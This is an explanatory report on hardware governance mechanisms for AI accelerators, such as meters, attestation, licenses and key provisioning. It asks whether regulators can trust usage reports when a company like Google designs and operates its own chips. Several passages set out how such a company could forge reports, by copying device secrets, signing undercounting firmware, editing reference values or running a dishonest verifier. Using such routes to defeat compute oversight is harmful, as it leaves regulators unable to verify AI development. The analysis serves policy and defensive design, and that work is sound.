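# Who holds the keys when an AI developer runs governance features on its own chips

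## Governance features on chips that only their designer operates

Large AI models run on accelerators, chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). A governance feature is a function on or beside such a chip that reports or limits its use for the benefit of an outside party, such as a regulator that wants to know how much computation went into a model. The reports are useful only if the outside party can tell genuine ones from forgeries, so proposals for these features rely on cryptographic keys.

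Most writing on chip governance features is about chips that one company designs and another buys. But some of the largest AI developers design their own accelerators and run them in their own data centers. Such a company would by default hold every key that the chips' reports depend on, including reports about its own conduct.

### Meters, location checks and licenses

The simplest governance feature is a usage meter. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes one that counts clock cycles, or some other sign of computational activity, and signs the count with a key unique to the chip. Regulators care about such counts because some of their rules set thresholds for computation. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).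 If a chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, reaching that threshold would take 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 29 days on ten thousand chips. No single chip's count would stand out, so the regulator has to add up the reports from the whole fleet and know that no chips are missing from the total.

To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a random number, the chip signs the number and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Using several servers narrows the area down, but internet traffic takes detours, so real estimates are much less precise than the speed of light would allow.

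An operating license goes further and can stop the chip. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a chip that works only while it has a license key, which the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews. In a variant called offline licensing, the chip uses up its license as it computes, then slows down or switches off when the license runs out. Researchers have also proposed caps on how many chips can exchange data at high speed, which would keep a buyer from assembling a cluster large enough to train a frontier model. If such a cap is adjustable, someone must hold the key that authorizes a change.

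Much of the interest in on-chip governance came from export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced accelerators to China but has trouble tracking where the chips go after they are sold. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Chips that responded to location checks would have revealed the move.

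Domestic regulation is a second reason. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all depended on figures that developers report about themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. Treaties are a third reason. If each side suspects the other of training in secret, each has an incentive to race, and O'Gara and colleagues argue that reports both sides can verify would weaken that incentive.

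For chips that never leave their designer's buildings, preventing smuggling is mostly no longer a motive, but the other two motives remain. The location check would be used to verify that all the company's chips are at the sites it has declared, rather than to detect whether somebody carried a chip into a forbidden country.

### Signatures, secure boot and attestation

These features rely on the same few tools. The first is the hash, a short, fixed-length number that serves as a fingerprint for a file of any size. The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a number that begins 2cf24dba in hexadecimal, and "Hello", with a capital, into one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one, so matching hashes are good evidence that two files are identical.

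A key pair consists of a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The owner makes a digital signature with the private key, and anyone else can check it with the public key. In a toy version of RSA, an old and still common scheme, the public key is the numbers 3 and 33, and the private key is 7. Suppose a chip's usage report has the hash 4. The chip raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The regulator raises 16 to the 3rd power, gets 4,096, divides by 33 and finds a remainder of 4, which matches the hash of the report. If someone had altered the report on the way, its hash would almost certainly be different and the check would fail. Real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long, which keeps an outsider from working out the private key from the public one.

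Firmware is the low-level software that runs on the chip itself, such as the code that would read a meter and send out the total. Fuses are microscopic links in the circuit that a manufacturer can blow once and never restore. A row of 256 fuses, each blown or intact, stores a 256-bit number for the life of the chip. That number may be a secret key or the hash of a public key that the chip is meant to trust.

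When the chip powers up, nothing earlier can check the first code that runs. That code is part of the root of trust, the small piece of hardware and fixed code on which all later checks depend. The root of trust is typically a short program in read-only memory together with the fuses. The program begins a process called secure boot. It hashes the firmware, checks the firmware's signature with the public key that the fuses identify, and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid. If an engineer rewrites the meter's code so that it counts only every second operation, the chip will not start with the new code unless the engineer can also get it signed.

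The chip reports the result to an outsider through attestation. A verifier, the person or service that decides whether to accept the chip's report, sends a fresh random number. The chip signs that number together with the hash of the firmware it is running, so nobody can reuse an old answer. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with a reference value, which is the hash of the approved firmware. If the two hashes differ, the chip is running different firmware.

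Checking a signature proves only that someone with a particular private key signed a particular message. To believe that the message is true, and that the key is inside a chip with no copy elsewhere, the verifier has to trust the people who made the chip, loaded the key and signed the firmware.

### From the 2024 design to the 2026 survey

*Secure, Governable Chips*, published by CNAS in January 2024, proposes a security module on every high-performance data-center chip. The module blocks the chip unless it has valid, current firmware and, where the rules require one, a current license. The firmware can enforce limits on use and answer requests for attestation. Because the chip would not run on outdated firmware, an operator could not keep an old version to exploit a known security hole.

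CNAS pointed out that much of the technology for these features was already in use for other purposes. Mechanisms on the iPhone's chips block unauthorized applications, and Google checks remotely that the chips in its data centers have not been compromised. Google's case is the closest to that of an AI developer running governance features on its own chips, but Google does these checks to catch intruders, so it has every reason to want accurate results. If a regulator used the same machinery to query the chips, Google might prefer a false answer.

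CNAS noted that existing commercial versions of these features do not usually defend against a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to close this gap. For places inspectors can visit, it suggested a cheaper intermediate step of using chips that show indelible marks of tampering. The report uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around a mechanism, explicitly including a company that is evading regulation. But its first application was exported chips, where the company that designed the chip is on the same side as those checking compliance.

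In its December 2024 working paper, CNAS was more selective. It said chipmakers could implement country-level location checks immediately and called for research on the rest. It also wanted policymakers to see that hardware security features include both good and bad designs. Its examples were Apple's Secure Enclave, the security module in iPhones and MacBooks that protects the customer's data, and the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip, which had a built-in back door for government officials.

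O'Gara and colleagues drew on an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy, and much of their survey lists attacks and unsolved problems. An operator could tamper with the meter, pad a training run with irrelevant computation to disguise it, or spread the work over several data centers. Ansari's April 2026 survey sorted 20 mechanisms by readiness, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The mechanisms that a treaty would most need ranked among the least developed.

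The best-documented existing features are on Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022. The manufacturer fuses keys into it, and it has secure boot, attestation reports, and counters for floating-point operations, memory accesses, traffic between chips and power draw. A meter for regulators could in principle be built from those counters. But Nvidia designed them for debugging, and software can reach them through firmware interfaces, so Ansari judged this the weakest of three meter designs against an operator who wants to cheat. Google's own hardware recently gained a related feature. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that the TPU 8tx, announced in November 2026, is the company's first "confidential" TPU, meaning it works with a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's administrator cannot read and whose code can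 be attested. The host processors come from AMD, so part of the evidence about an 8tx would depend on a chip that Google did not design. Google probably chose these processors because its audited software for confidential computing runs only on that family.

Location checks in software are close to ready, and Ansari cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers. A meter or an off-switch that could resist tampering by its own operator is still a proposal. The hard parts are physical security and time, since Ansari estimates that such chips would take a further four years after development to become widespread. Space on the chip does not seem to be an obstacle. One design scatters 10,000 small security blocks over the circuit, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors and able to halt a piece of essential logic. Together they would use at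 most 400 million transistors, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. The least developed proposal is a scheme in which a large training run starts only after several parties have each signed their approval. It comes closest to dividing keys between a company and outsiders, but nobody has built a prototype, and how to manage the keys is among the open questions.

### When designer and operator are the same company

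Nvidia designs the H100, installs its keys and signs its firmware, while the customer keeps the chip in its own data center. The customer cannot forge a report to a regulator about how it uses the chip without breaking into the chip or stealing a key from Nvidia. Nvidia has an interest of its own, since strict controls may reduce its sales, but the report covers the customer's conduct. A regulator who trusts Nvidia despite that interest has grounds to believe the report.

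In a self-operated fleet, meaning accelerators run only by the company that designed them, an engineer who doctors the meter works for the same company that signs the firmware. That company also knows which keys went into which chips and publishes the reference values that a verifier would compare the chips' answers against. CNAS's license is renewed by "the manufacturer (or a regulator)". On an exported chip, the license binds the buyer whichever of the two renews it, but in a self-operated fleet, a license from the manufacturer is one that the company issues to itself.

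Several of the mechanisms that Ansari rates as deployable today or soon are also undermined when a developer acts as its own cloud provider. Cloud providers can track a customer's chip-hours through billing records, verify the customer's identity, and suspend the account. All three depend on the provider and the customer having separate interests. When Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs, no outside provider can perform these checks or cut off access.

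In 2026, companies that had kept their accelerators to themselves began to sell them, which changed how much hardware is operated only by its designer. Ghoshal (2026), in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, reported that Google first delivered TPUs to customers' data centers in the second quarter of the year. By November, Google had nearly 100 TPU customers, including those who rent through its cloud, according to Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, a post by Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure. Meta is one of the outside users, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Oracle's cloud is due to offer TPUs in 2027, the first rival cloud to do so, according to Hale (2026), in *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute*. Google still keeps most of its TPUs,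 to use itself or rent out. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July that the first priority was having enough for frontier AI development.

Amazon is about a year and a half behind. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, indicated only this summer that the company might sell its Trainium accelerators to data centers it does not operate (Chen, 2026, *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*). Amazon now firmly plans to begin shipments in late 2027, and its engineers are already testing Trainium in data centers that its cloud division, AWS, did not build, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). Until shipments begin, Trainium remains close to a fleet that only Amazon operates, apart from these tests.

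Microsoft's Maia looks closer to being a chip that only its designer operates. From 2027, Microsoft will deploy several gigawatts of Maia as the main system for running its own AI products, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026). Meta uses Google's chips but also developed its own family, MTIA, for its own services. It is less certain whether that is still MTIA's only use at the end of 2026.

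Whether a chip is "self-operated" thus depends on who runs it, so some chips of a given design can be self-operated while others are not. Google and a customer can check on each other when the customer runs a TPU in its own building, but that check is missing when Google runs the same model in-house, because Google is then both designer and operator. The sales may still help outsiders a little, because an independent laboratory could obtain a TPU and take it apart. The laboratory would then need some reason to think that the chips Google kept are the same.

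Renting chips to another developer is an intermediate case. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed billions of dollars to Amazon's Trainium chips. As long as the chips stay with AWS, Amazon both designs and operates them, but the developer whose training run a regulator might ask about is a separate company, and Amazon has records of what it rented out. The problem is greatest when one company designs the accelerators, runs them and trains its own frontier models on them, as Google does.

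An outside party that wanted believable reports from such a company would have to ask for some of the keys or for a say in how the company uses them. A regulator might install the secret keys in the chips, co-sign the firmware, or run the service that checks the attestations. Each option would take a different power from the company, with a different loss of security and speed. The central questions are who could be given which keys and whether outsiders would then have good reason to believe the chips' reports.

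## The keys involved and what each lets its holder do

A usage report from an accelerator carries one signature, but a regulator who accepts it also relies on the secrets and decisions of those who certified the signing key, approved the firmware that wrote the report, and decided which firmware counts as approved. In a self-operated fleet, the same company does all three by default.

### The roles in remote attestation

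Engineers usually describe attestation using the terms in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (Internet Engineering Task Force RFC 9334). The attester is the device, which produces signed evidence about itself. The endorser, typically the manufacturer, states that the device is genuine and that it measures and signs its state properly. The reference value provider, also typically the manufacturer, supplies the hashes of acceptable firmware. The verifier checks the evidence against the endorsements and reference values and signs a result, which the relying party acts on.

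Birkholz and colleagues compare one such arrangement to a passport. A citizen, the attester, takes a birth certificate to the passport office, the verifier, and later shows the passport at an immigration desk, the relying party. The officers at the desk trust the passport office, so they don't examine birth certificates.

In a self-operated fleet, the AI developer owns the attesters, certifies their keys, publishes the reference values and runs the verifier. The regulator is only the relying party, so the developer could give it false attestation results that it could not detect by inspecting them, however carefully.

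RFC 9334 allows one organization to fill several roles. Birkholz and colleagues tell implementers to check that the system is still secure when those roles aren't separated, but leave the method to them. They also warn that anyone who can change the endorsements or reference values can defeat the attestation process, and that in many cases, such as a user's mobile phone, a device's owner must not be able to extract its keys. A phone's manufacturer can keep the keys from the phone's owner, but an AI developer that runs accelerators it designed is both designer and owner.

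Recent work still relies on this separation. In *TrustMee*, Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) designed a verifier that can handle evidence from many kinds of processor. They allow for a cloud provider that controls the operating system and network around a processor, but assume that it cannot make the processor sign false statements about itself. That assumption is reasonable when Intel or AMD made the processor, but a regulator would want to check it when the cloud provider designed the chip.

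### How a chip derives its signing keys

A chip could simply store one signing key, but then altered firmware might use the key as easily as approved firmware. The scheme in the Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), known as DICE, avoids this by giving each version of the firmware different keys. The chip starts with a random device secret and computes

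new secret = HMAC(device secret, H(next code))

where H is a hash function and HMAC mixes a secret with a message in such a way that nobody can work back from the result to the secret.

Pigweed's *Open Profile for DICE*, a more detailed version of the scheme from an open-source firmware project, adds certificates. In outline, the chip does the following each time it starts:

1. It runs the fixed code in its read-only memory. Only this code can read the device secret.
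2. The fixed code hashes the first piece of firmware, together with settings that affect security, such as whether debugging is on and which public key the chip uses to check firmware signatures.
3. It mixes this hash with the device secret to get a new secret.
4. It derives one key pair from the device secret and another from the new secret.
5. With the private key from the device secret, it signs a certificate for the public key from the new secret. The certificate records what the chip measured, including the firmware's hash.
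6. It erases the private key it has just used, blocks access to the device secret until the next restart, and hands the new secret and the certificate to the firmware.

The firmware then repeats the procedure for the next piece of code, using the new secret in place of the device secret. During manufacture, a certificate authority certifies the public key derived from the device secret. A verifier can therefore follow the certificates from a signed report back to that authority.

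In a toy version, let the device secret be 6. Each stage adds the hash of the next code to its secret, raises 5 to the sum, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder as the next secret. If the first piece of firmware has the hash 4, the chip computes 5^10 and gets the secret 9. If the second piece has the hash 7, it computes 5^16 and gets 3. If someone alters the first piece so that its hash becomes 5, the two secrets become 22 and 17, even though nobody touched the second piece. The altered firmware cannot sign with the old keys, and its certificate shows the wrong hash.

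Some AI developers already plan to use this scheme in their own chips. According to the specification for Caliptra, an open-source root of trust based on DICE, Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in the cloud chips they design themselves (CHIPS Alliance, 2025). Caliptra also lets a chip's owner add a second random secret after delivery, so that a thief who copied the device secret earlier cannot impersonate the chip. OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, likewise combines a secret from the chip's creator with one for its owner (OpenTitan, *Identities and Root Keys*). If one company is both creator and owner, the second secret does not involve an independent party.

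DICE is good at exposing altered firmware, but it does little against someone who has the device secret. The Trusted Computing Group notes that the manufacturer or the owner may know this secret, depending on how it got into the chip. A company with a copy could use a laptop to derive the same keys as a chip running the approved firmware, since it also knows that firmware and the settings.

Even a company that kept no copies of the keys has the chips in its own buildings. Many AI chips can already sign with an internal key, but according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), it is unclear how well they would resist a determined attacker. Caliptra's threat model excludes attacks that involve opening the chip's package.

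Another gap is that, on some chips, the manufacturer can update the DICE code itself. Such an update normally leaves the derived secrets unchanged, so a verifier would see no difference. The Trusted Computing Group says these updates must be "inherently trusted".

### Eight powers and their holders

A debug-unlock credential opens a port that lets engineers read and change a chip's internal state to find faults. A revocation list names keys that verifiers should no longer accept, such as stolen ones.

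| Key or power | What it does | Default holder in a self-operated fleet | What a dishonest holder could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device secret | Produces the keys with which the chip signs | The chip, and the company if it kept a copy | Sign false reports in the chip's name on any computer |
| Endorsement key | Certifies that a device key belongs to a genuine chip | The company's certificate authority | Certify a key that is on a server and not in a chip |
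| Firmware-signing key | Approves the firmware that the chip will run | The company | Approve firmware that undercounts or ignores licenses |
| Debug-unlock credential | Opens the chip's internal state to engineers | The company | Overwrite a counter or change code in memory |
| License-signing key | Lets the chip go on computing | The company, unless a regulator takes it | Issue unlimited licenses, or stop the chips by withholding them |
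| Reference values | Tell the verifier which firmware to accept | The company, which publishes them | Add the hash of doctored firmware |
| Revocation list | Tells the verifier which keys to reject | The company | Leave out a key that it knows to be stolen or copied |
| Verifier service | Checks the evidence and signs the result | The company | Sign a favorable result without checking anything |

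The reference values and the revocation list are not secret, but whoever can edit them can influence the result as much as some of the key holders can.

The debug credential is less dangerous in a well-designed chip. Under the Trusted Computing Group's rules, any attempt to read the device secret while the debug port is open must fail or return an unrelated value. Caliptra also erases its working secrets when debugging begins, and its certificates record whether debugging was locked when the chip started. A verifier can then reject reports from a chip in debug mode, if the verifier's operator chooses to.

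A registry could replace the certificate authority. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* permits each chip to sign its own certificate and verifiers to look the chip up in a list of genuine devices. It acknowledges that trusting such a registry is no different from trusting the chip creator's certificate authority. If the company runs the registry, it still decides which keys count as genuine.

### One report, from the counter to the regulator

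Suppose an accelerator computed for 700 hours last month and the company wants the regulator to believe it was 400. The report passes through six steps, and the company could interfere at each one.

1. A circuit on the chip counts clock cycles. At 1.5 billion cycles a second, 700 hours come to about 3.8 × 10^15 cycles. The company designed this circuit and could have made it skip some of them. An engineer with the debug credential might also overwrite the total.
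2. Firmware reads the counter, converts the total to hours and writes a report that includes the verifier's random number. The company could sign firmware that writes 400 where it should write 700. Since this firmware has a new hash, the company would also have to add that hash to the reference values.
3. The chip signs the report with a key derived from the device secret. With a copy of the secret, the company could write and sign its own report of 400 hours, giving the hash of the approved firmware. The random number does not prevent this, because the company's computer can include it just as the chip would.
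4. The chip attaches the certificates that connect its signing key to the company's certificate authority. The authority could instead certify a key on a server as if it belonged to this chip, and the server could then answer in the chip's place.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the certificates, consults the revocation list, compares the firmware's hash with the reference value and signs the result. A dishonest verifier could sign a result of 400 hours without having received any report at all.
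6. The regulator checks the verifier's signature and adds 400 hours to the fleet's total. All the checks that the regulator is able to make succeed. The company could also have left the chip off its list of devices, in which case the regulator would never have expected a report from it.

Several of these forgeries would require only one of the eight powers, such as those that use a copied device secret, a dishonest certificate authority or a dishonest verifier. Doctored firmware requires two if the verifier is honest, because it has to pass both secure boot and the comparison with the reference values. The debug credential is enough on its own only if the chip fails to record that debugging was on.

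The random number proves that the chip signed the report after the verifier sent the number, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that the values in the report may be much older. Firmware could save an earlier total and sign it together with this month's random number. To prevent this, the regulator would want approved firmware that reads the counter again for every report.

### Keys that prove and keys that control

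The device secret, the endorsement key and the verifier's signing key are used only to prove claims. Misusing them misleads the regulator but doesn't affect how the chips work, whereas the holder of the license-signing key can stop a chip.

A regulator can check a signature with public keys alone, so it does not need the device secrets. It does need assurance that nobody can use those secrets outside the chips. If the regulator kept copies, it could forge reports, and neither side in a dispute could use a signature to prove who was lying. A license-signing key, by contrast, gives a regulator power only if the regulator holds it, and the chips then depend on the regulator for new licenses.

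*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a system in which the people affected by an AI agent decide together whether it may keep running. A signed license carries out their decision by giving the agent a limited amount of computation. The paper describes whoever holds the signing key as "the governance authority" and treats custody of the key as a basic assumption of the system. This is right, because a company that could sign licenses itself could ignore any vote it lost.

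*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gives a concrete design for offline licensing, in which a chip uses up its license as it computes. Each license specifies the chip it is for, the number of clock cycles it allows and a license number. The chip checks the regulator's signature and accepts a license only if its number is higher than any the chip has used before. Petrie's example license allows 10^15 cycles, which would last a little under eight days at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

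Such licenses would also limit how much a company could understate its usage. A regulator that had issued 10,000 of them would know, without any usage reports, that the fleet had run at most 10^19 cycles under them.

All of this depends on the firmware, which the chip's manufacturer signs and which contains the regulator's public key in Petrie's design. The manufacturer could therefore release a version that contains a different public key or skips the license check. Petrie's list of possible attacks includes theft of the manufacturer's signing key and an employee creating modified firmware. He also advises against letting manufacturers decide who gets a license, because they have a conflict of interest. That conflict is greater when a developer runs its own chips, because the company that needs the license also signs the firmware that checks it.

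Whoever holds the firmware-signing key can turn a feature that only verifies how a chip is used into one that also restricts its use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure around an AI chip, with a second processor that verifies claims about the chip's use. Depending on its firmware, the same processor could also enforce rules.

### Moving one key outside

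If the regulator takes over the verifier and the company keeps everything else, the company can still use a copied device secret to sign a false report of "400 hours". The signature and certificates are valid and the report contains the hash of approved firmware, so the regulator's staff have to accept it even if they check every report honestly.

Taking over the reference values instead would not help much either. An independent laboratory might read the firmware's source code and publish the hashes of versions that count correctly. These hashes would expose doctored firmware if someone honest compared them with the hash of the firmware on the chip, but the verifier makes that comparison, and the company would still run it.

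An outsider with the endorsement key would have to decide which device keys to certify. The outsider could not tell from a public key alone whether the matching private key is in a chip, on a server or in both places, and would need to know how the private key got into the chip at the factory.

If outsiders installed the device secrets and the company had no copies, the company could no longer forge those chips' signatures. But it could still sign firmware that undercounts and add that firmware's hash to the reference values. The chips would then use their genuine keys to sign false numbers.

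For usage reports to be believable, the company would have to give up several powers at once. It must have no copies of the device secrets, and someone who has confirmed this must certify the keys. Outsiders must also approve the reference values and run the verifier, including its revocation list. The company could then keep the firmware-signing key, because the verifier would detect any firmware that outsiders had not approved.

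A license needs stronger protection because the chip enforces it without a verifier. By the time a verifier noticed unapproved firmware, the chips might have been running without a license for days. To protect a license, an outsider would therefore need the power to block new firmware before it runs.

Moving a single key outside the company would still have some value. An outside verifier would keep its own record of every report, so the company could not quietly change its numbers later. It would also be harder for a lone employee to falsify a report. But even if outsiders held all these powers, the company would still have designed the counter, and the regulator would need another way to find chips that the company never registered.

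## How keys are put into chips at manufacture, and who could do it

A regulator who accepts a chip's signature assumes that no copy of the chip's device secret exists outside the chip. That depends on what happened in a factory, perhaps years before the chip's first usage report, at a stage engineers call provisioning. During provisioning, the chip gets its secret, and someone registers or certifies the matching public key.

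Companies that design AI accelerators mostly hire others to make them. One foundry, TSMC of Taiwan, makes the vast majority of the relevant chips, according to *Keep the Future Human* (2023). A foundry prints many copies of the circuit, called dies, onto each silicon wafer. After a first round of tests, a contractor cuts up the wafer, mounts the good dies in packages and tests them again. Chips usually get their keys during these tests, when they first have power and a connection to a computer.

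### Google's procedure for Titan

Titan is a small security chip that Google designs for its own data centers. It can sit beside a processor or an AI accelerator and check that device's firmware at start-up. Google's *Titan hardware chip* (2025) describes how each Titan gets its keys in a secure room at the test contractor's plant. Four cameras monitor the room, the door should open only in an emergency, and nobody is inside while the machines are running.

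1. The new chip enters through an enclosure in the wall, and a machine presses it onto a bed of pins that supply power.
2. Another Titan chip, called the Scribe, sends it the provisioning firmware. The new chip checks the firmware's signature with a public key fixed in its read-only memory.
3. The firmware takes a random number from a generator on the chip and burns it into the fuses as the device secret. The Scribe never learns this number.
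4. The chip derives a key pair from the secret and writes a manifest that contains the public key. It authenticates the manifest with a "class key", which is built into the circuit design.
5. The Scribe signs the manifest with a key of its own, and the manifest goes into Google's registry.

When Google later installs a machine, its servers look up the Titan's public key in the registry to confirm that the chip is authentic.

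Anyone who could misuse a Scribe could get false chips into the registry, so Google protects the Scribes. It registers each one in person under a k-of-n quorum, which requires any k of n key holders to act together. Under a 3-of-5 quorum, for example, two corrupt employees could not register a false Scribe. The Scribe keeps its signing key only in memory that loses its contents without power, so a thief who carried it out of the room would have a chip with no key. Each time the Scribe powers on, it must fetch an encrypted copy of the key that only it can decrypt.

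This protects Google well against the contractor, whose staff never see a device secret and cannot sign a manifest without a Scribe. It does much less to protect a regulator against Google, because Google designed the random number generator, controls the provisioning firmware, appoints the Scribes and owns the registry. Google could register a key that exists only on a server, and nobody outside the company would notice. The quorum would help a regulator only if some of its members worked for someone other than Google.

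A Titan is also separate from the accelerator beside it, so a list of Titans doesn't identify individual accelerators. Google says newer versions use roots of trust integrated into the main chip, because an attacker can insert a device between a separate security chip and the rest of the machine. Integration would also help a regulator, because each registered key would then belong to an accelerator.

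### Caliptra's three scenarios

Caliptra, the open root of trust that Google and Microsoft have committed to using, leaves companies to decide who does the provisioning. *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, a slide deck by Trippel, Munjal and other engineers from the two companies, distinguishes three cases. In each, the tester extracts from the chip a certificate request, which contains the chip's public key for a certificate authority to endorse.

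| Case | Installs the device secret | Collects the request | Endorses the key | State of the chip on delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor and owner are the same company | Owner | Owner | Owner, immediately or later | Owner runs all the provisioning equipment |
| Vendor builds for one owner | Vendor | Vendor, which sends it to the owner | Owner, when the chips arrive | Has a secret but no certificate |
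| Vendor builds for the open market | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Complete, though the owner can add a secret later |

A self-operated fleet falls under the first case, where no step involves a second company. Endorsement is probably the easiest step to give to an outsider. The owner can already store the requests in a database and endorse them later, so an independent certificate authority could endorse them without access to the production line.

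In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, the tester first unlocks the chip, tests it and burns in passwords for the later stages. Next, it burns in the device secret and hashes of the public keys that secure boot will use. It only then extracts the certificate request, gets the key endorsed and switches the chip to its production state. Fuses record each change of state, so the chip cannot return to an earlier one. Whoever controls this station decides what secret the chip has and whose firmware it will accept.

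A CHIPS Alliance guide recommends an "external" certificate authority on an isolated manufacturing network. "External" seems to mean external to the chip, since the guide does not recommend that a different company run the authority. A company could therefore follow all of the guide's advice and still hold every key. The advice is also optional and does not cover how to secure the provisioning equipment.

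### Injected, generated and measured secrets

A chip can get its secret from outside or make its own, and OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* supports both. In the first method, called injection, a provisioning computer on the factory floor generates the secret inside a hardware security module, a device built to hold keys. It encrypts the secret so that only the intended chip can read it, not the test equipment that passes it along. But the secret existed outside the chip for a time, and nobody can prove afterwards that no copy survives.

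In the self-generation method, the chip makes its own secret, as a Titan does, and only the public key leaves it. This is much better for a regulator, but only if the random number generator has not been rigged. Suppose the generator could produce only 2^32 different secrets, about 4.3 billion. A company that knew this could test a million a second by deriving the public key from each and comparing it with the chip's, and would find the secret in at most 72 minutes. An outsider looking at the public keys would see nothing unusual.

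A physically unclonable function (PUF) lets a chip compute its secret each time it starts instead of storing it. When a memory cell powers up, it settles at 0 or 1, and tiny differences between transistors make most cells settle the same way every time. The pattern over thousands of cells differs from chip to chip, and the chip can compute its secret from that pattern. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain that this protects the secret from scanning equipment that reads a chip passively. They also suggest deriving a key from measurements of a conductive mesh in the wall of a sealed enclosure, so that cutting through the mesh would destroy the key. But computing the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks.

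If the chip really makes its own secret and keeps it, power shifts to whoever endorses and registers the public keys. Physical unclonable functions (PUFs) do not change this, because identifying chips by PUF requires an extensive registration database (*Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory*, 2019).

Whoever endorses a key needs evidence that it came from a real chip. In OpenTitan's design, the chip authenticates its public key with a value that only the chip and the provisioning computer should be able to compute. The design does not rely on the foundry or the test contractor to keep secrets, but it does rely on the two not colluding to break this check. An AI developer that designed the chip and runs the provisioning computer could compute the value without colluding with anyone and make a server look like a new chip.

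Security researchers have mostly studied other attackers. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) considers a test site that copies a real chip's identity and registers a counterfeit under it. It proposes deriving the identity from physical unclonable functions (PUFs) and refusing to register the same chip twice. That stops duplicates, but a company that runs the registry could still register a chip that doesn't exist. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that hardware security research often treats the manufacturer as untrusted. They also consider an untrusted designer, and list secure key generation among the problems this adds.

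### Who else could provision the chips

An AI developer could give some or all of this work to others. The table compares the candidates.

| Who provisions | What it would see | What it could forge | Cost in yield and schedule | Whose law it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | The circuit layout, the number of wafers, and any secrets it injects | Extra chips, and reports signed with copied secrets | Little delay, but some dies with keys would fail later tests | That of the country where the plant is, often Taiwan |
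| Test contractor | Every packaged chip, its test results and its public key | Copied identities and false scrap figures | Least delay, since the chips are already on its testers | That of the country where the plant is |
| Independent certificate authority | Public keys, and whatever evidence comes with them | Certificates for keys that are in no chip | Little if it certifies later, but an outage could stop a line that needs live answers | That of its home country, which could order it to certify or revoke keys |
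| Government body | Whatever the law lets it demand | Certificates, and reports too if it kept copies of secrets | Inspections and staff clearances could hold up production | Its own |
| Several parties jointly | The same records, each checking the others | Nothing, unless enough of them collude | Probably the slowest, since one absence can stop work | That of each member |

Having the foundry or the test contractor put in the keys would cause the least disruption, but both depend on the AI developer for orders and might lose a large customer by reporting a discrepancy. They would be more useful for counting chips than for holding keys. The foundry already has to track wafers to bill for them.

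An independent certificate authority could be more impartial, and it would have no power to stop the chips. But it might know very little about the keys it certified. It could fix this by owning the Scribe, or a similar device, and certifying only keys that came through that device. It would also have to control the room where the device is used, because otherwise an engineer could connect a computer to the device's pins in place of a chip.

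Governments have put keys into chips before. The back door in the Clipper chip, a US encryption device of the 1990s, relied on a unique key in each chip. Denning and Smid described in *Key Escrowing Today* how technicians programmed these chips inside a facility built for classified work. Officers from the Treasury and the National Institute of Standards and Technology had to be present but were not allowed to program the chips themselves. If an officer had to leave the room, everyone left, and only officers from both agencies together could reopen it.

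Each agency brought a random seed, and a workstation mixed the two seeds with further random input to produce a key for each chip. It then split each key into two parts, one for each agency, so that neither agency could learn anything about the key from its part alone. For example, if a key is 1011 and the first part is a random 0110, the second part is 1101, which has a 1 wherever the key and the first part differ.

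The equipment for programming Clipper chips could handle about 120 an hour. At that rate, 100,000 chips would take about 35 days around the clock, so an AI developer would want several machines. According to the Crypto Museum, programming initially raised the price of a Clipper chip from $16 to $26. An extra $10 per chip would matter less than the time, because it is tiny compared with the price of an AI accelerator.

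Keeping copies of the keys, as Clipper's agencies did, would make it possible to forge usage reports. But Clipper's method of mixing seeds is worth keeping. If the chip itself combined a seed from the company, a seed from the regulator and its own random number, nobody could predict the secret as long as one of the three was random and private. However, the designer could build a chip that ignored the regulator's seed, and it would look the same from outside.

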